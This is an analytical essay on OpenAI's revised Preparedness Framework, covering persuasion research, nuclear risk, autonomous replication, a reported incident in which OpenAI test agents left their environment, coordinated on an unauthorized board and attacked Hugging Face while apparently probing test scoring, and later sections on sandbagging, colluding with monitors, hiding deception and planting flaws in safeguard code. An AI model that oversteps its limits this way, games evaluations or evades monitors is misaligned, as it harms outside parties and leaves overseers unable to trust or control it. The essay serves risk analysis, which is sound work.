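Goldman and Kahn gathered reactions for Fortune the day after OpenAI published version 2. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given the "increasing persuasive power" of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, thought OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. She may well be right about them, but OpenAI deliberately set its threshold for severe harm above harms to individuals. Her argument supports lowering that threshold but doesn't show that persuasion meets it.

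Others were less critical. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own rules on how people use its models. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously found this reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released and that its effects are more mixed than those of weapons or hacking. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that conversations with chatbots could make people question conspiracy theories. But persuasion is not unique in this, since knowledge of virology can also help both doctors and terrorists.

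Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it.

### A contest between models and human persuaders

A year later, there was good evidence that models had become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by the UK AI Security Institute, describes four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In these experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with either a human persuader or an AI model.

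In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, moved people's ratings by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

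| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

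Most of the humans could win prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them a good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves. Coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human speed and length, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

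The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

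### Whether persuasive success means severe harm

Moving someone 13 points on a rating scale causes no injury by itself, so OpenAI would need a threat model that connects this persuasive ability to thousands of casualties or enormous losses to meet the "severe" criterion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile group uses a model to try to talk ten million people out of a vaccine during an epidemic. If one in a hundred refuses the vaccine as a result, and the disease kills one in fifty of those who refuse, 2,000 people die. The experiments don't support any of these numbers, because they measured opinions about policy and donations of a few pence. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behavior.

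Real campaigns would also have trouble reaching people. The researchers paid volunteers to talk with a stranger for a quarter of an hour, but outside an experiment, most people would probably ignore the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

The fading of the effects supports OpenAI more for some harms than for others. If the harm is a lasting change in what a population believes, the follow-up is reassuring. But a voter who talks to a model the evening before an election has to stay persuaded for only one day, and the country won't rerun the election when opinions drift back. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster also has to be persuaded only briefly, and changing their mind later won't recover the money. Persuasion could meet the fifth criterion when it leads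 to a single irreversible decision.

The experiments strengthen the case for "net new" more than the case for "severe". The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a million 14-minute conversations with them would cost about £33 million. A model could hold all of those conversations at once for the price of the computing power, and the experiments suggest it would be more persuasive.

They also show that researchers can measure persuasion, although seven months of experiments with thousands of people would be too slow for OpenAI's release schedule. Counting the checkable claims in a model's messages might be a quick substitute, since that count predicted persuasiveness well. But neither method measures how many people a campaign could reach, so scores wouldn't closely track the potential for severe harm. The anonymous researcher had a point, and persuasion may also fail the "measurable" criterion.

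OpenAI therefore has a reasonable case for not tracking persuasion, but a much weaker one for leaving it out of the Research Categories, since a capability doesn't have to pass the test to belong there. One of those categories, long-range autonomy, already includes a form of persuasion, because OpenAI's definition covers "successful social engineering attacks", in which an attacker tricks people into giving up access or information.

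### What OpenAI does about persuasion instead

OpenAI forbids customers from using its models for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates influence operations that use its products. It still studies how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being, but it has not set thresholds for these that would delay a release.

The rules depend heavily on OpenAI noticing when someone breaks them. In the experiments, OpenAI's models argued for the policy positions researchers assigned them, so OpenAI probably can't rely on refusals alone. Monitoring can catch an organized campaign that sends many similar messages from linked accounts, but a single persuasive conversation may look much like an ordinary discussion of politics.

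OpenAI expects solutions from society, and points to C2PA, a coalition that develops ways to record where digital content came from, and to its own support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. Such records can expose a faked video, but they are less useful against a text conversation full of plausible claims. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far hasn't found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

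OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in October 2026, making human agency one of its five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This addresses manipulation more directly than the labels do, since it concerns how a model treats the user. But OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

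### Nuclear and radiological weapons

One of OpenAI's two reasons for demoting nuclear weapons is secrecy. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working bomb is secret, and OpenAI writes that nobody can study the subject fully "outside a classified context". Secrecy affects whether the risk is measurable, because the company would struggle to write a good test without knowing the right answers.

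The other reason is that a bomb requires specialized equipment and fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A model can't supply either, so it is harder to show how its help would lead to an explosion. This matters for judging whether the risk is plausible.

A government could solve the first problem by lending experts with security clearance to OpenAI or by running the tests itself, but the second problem would remain. Suppose a weapons program needs three years to design a bomb and five years to produce the material, and does both at the same time. A model that halves the design time would not produce a bomb any sooner, because the material would still take five years. To shorten the program, the model would have to speed up production of the material.

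The physical barriers are less reassuring if a government already has the nuclear material. OpenAI's definition of the category includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", which fits a secret state program better than a terrorist group. Better design work might save such a program years.

Nuclear weapons meet the criteria for the size and speed of harm, since an explosion in a city would kill thousands at once.

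OpenAI gives no separate reason for demoting radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They don't require fissile material and probably depend less on secret knowledge, so neither of its reasons for demoting nuclear weapons fits them well. OpenAI writes that nuclear risks are probably much more severe, which suggests it may doubt that a radiological attack would reach its threshold for severe harm. But an attack that made the center of a major city unusable might cause very large economic losses.

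Mowshowitz objects to most of the other exclusions but accepts this one because he considers biology by far the biggest threat of the four that OpenAI used to group together. OpenAI also still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests how well they do so. Those tests don't measure how much a model's answer would help someone build a bomb if it failed to refuse.

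### Autonomy and replication: the immature threat models

Version 2 counts a long series of unsupervised actions as long-range autonomy only if the actions are enough to realize a High threat model, such as a cyberattack. To qualify for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model must survive, copy itself and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI writes that the threat models for both risks are "not yet sufficiently mature". Both probably fail the "severe" criterion, which requires a plausible threat model, but they could also fail the "plausible" criterion if their threat models have missing steps.

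The explanation is odd for long-range autonomy, because the definition of that risk uses the High threat models that OpenAI has already written. OpenAI can describe how a cyberattack would cause severe harm, but it is presumably less able to describe why a model would start one without instructions and how the model would keep going without human help.

OpenAI's definition of replication covers only models that replicate without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. If a model hacked into other computers to copy itself, OpenAI would treat the danger as cybersecurity. The replication category still covers cases such as a model that earns money through fraud and uses it to rent computers. This definition avoids counting the same danger twice, but it also excludes one of the most obvious ways to replicate, which makes it harder to develop a convincing threat model for the remaining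 cases.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim of immaturity. He points out that autonomy was advancing quickly and that results from RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, had just suggested that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. The institute has since reported that models' success rate on its replication tests in controlled settings rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

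Replication requires several steps in a row, so such a rise may matter more than it appears to. If a model had to complete four independent steps with a 5 percent chance of success at each, it would succeed about six times in a million attempts (0.05⁴). With a 60 percent chance at each, it would succeed about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). Real replication could be much harder, because the owners of the computers might notice and a company could shut down the model's accounts.

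The tests weaken any claim that nobody can measure replication. They provide much less evidence about severe harm, because a copy of a model on a rented computer hasn't hurt anyone. The threat model still lacks an account of what the copies would do next, which a test of copying can't provide.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on autonomy comes from the incident that prompted OpenAI to rethink its safeguards. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. According to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

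Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, says the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The incident makes long-range autonomy much more plausible as a risk, because agents left their test environment, coordinated with one another and attacked an outside company without being told to. This comes close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, although people had given the agents a hacking task, which the agents extended to a target nobody had chosen.

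The attack is weaker evidence about replication. An agent can try to find out how a test works without trying to survive or pay for its own computers. OpenAI's definition of replication would also exclude the attack because the agents relied on hacking.

The incident also does not show that such an attack could cause severe harm. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate it. Even the higher figure is less than one thirteen-thousandth of $200 billion. The estimate leaves out Hugging Face's own losses and OpenAI's other expenses, but those would have to be enormous to bring the total near $200 billion.

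The incident can't settle how much harm autonomous attacks could do, because it shows how agents get into an organization but not what would follow if they attacked one on which lives depended. An optimist could conclude that such attacks are expensive nuisances, while a pessimist could reply that these agents happened to be looking for information about a test and that the same skills might do far more damage in a hospital network or a power grid. The incident does support the fifth criterion, since the attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

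Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or other use of models with tools. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, but that the incident had made them more urgent.

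### Why sandbagging and undermining safeguards matter

OpenAI does not say specifically why it left sandbagging and undermining safeguards off the main list. Both of its general reasons for using a Research Category could apply, since neither capability injures anyone directly and both depend partly on how a model tends to behave.

Tendencies are hard to measure because they depend on circumstances. At Hugging Face, 700 of the 1,200 agents, about 58 percent, joined the attack. The agents were exchanging messages and may have drawn one another in, so this was one event rather than 1,200 separate trials of how often the model misbehaves. The same agents might have behaved well if each had worked alone, or if the test had made its scoring clear.

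Sandbagging matters because it can make every other test unreliable. Suppose a model could answer 70 of 100 questions about laboratory work, and the threshold for High is 54. If it deliberately gets 20 of those 70 wrong, it scores 50 and appears safe. OpenAI might then release it without the safeguards a High model needs.

The precautionary ratings give some protection against sandbagging. OpenAI treats its most capable models as High in biology without waiting for proof, so sandbagging on biology tests would do little to change that rating. Sandbagging is more dangerous where OpenAI relies on a low score to conclude that a model is below a threshold, as it did when it rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. Those results aren't evidence that Astra sandbagged, but a model that did would produce the same kind of result.

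OpenAI's examples of a model undermining safeguards include deceiving people, colluding with the AI models that are supposed to oversee it, and gradually planting flaws in the safeguards' code. Such flaws could be especially hard to catch because OpenAI's models now write much of the software its researchers use, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary bug.

### The duties that apply anyway

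OpenAI can act on either risk without moving it onto the main list. In biology, it already counts refused questions as correct, which is the kind of cautious estimate that version 2 proposes for sandbagging. This works because OpenAI can see when a model refuses, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like a mistake, so OpenAI would have to suspect sandbagging before making such an estimate.

The listed response for undermining safeguards would require OpenAI to show that its safeguards hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that it had discovered in a model, once that model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, the same condition triggers a safeguards report on misalignment.

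The main table of requirements is narrower, because a High rating triggers safeguards against misaligned models only in cybersecurity. Stein-Perlman points this out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Mowshowitz finds it strange, since OpenAI writes that several categories involve the danger of a model acting alone. The difference would have mattered for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated in July 2025 as High in biology but not in cybersecurity. It matters less for Astra, which meets both conditions.

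When OpenAI has to guard against a misaligned model, it can rely on any of five claims. Each claim could be undermined by at least one of the excluded capabilities.

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI might use | How a model could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model cannot act alone | Low scores on tests of long-range autonomy | Sandbagging on those tests |
| It has good values | Testers and users find little deception or scheming | Hiding its deception |
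| It follows instructions | Consistent behavior in realistic tests or wide use | Behaving well only when it suspects a test |
| People and other models can oversee it | Monitors catch a deliberately harmful agent | Colluding with the monitors |
| It has no way to cause harm | Testers fail to break the barriers around it | Finding a way through that the testers missed |

The claims are stronger together than separately. If barriers fail one time in ten and monitors miss one attack in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred, provided the failures are unrelated. They may well be related, since a model skilled enough to break through the barriers may also be good at avoiding the monitors. In July, OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped and relied on the barriers alone.

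In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". It now combines isolation, monitoring and alignment at each stage of a model's development. This is a higher standard than that of version 2, which accepts a single claim for each route to harm.

The listed response to undermining safeguards also has a weakness that extra layers can only partly fix. It covers an ability or tendency that OpenAI has "discovered", and OpenAI would not discover sabotage that a model hid well. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack the barriers and try to contact agents they shouldn't reach. This avoids part of the problem because it tests the safeguards without waiting for a model to misbehave, but it relies on the attacking models trying as hard as they can, which a sandbagging model would not do.
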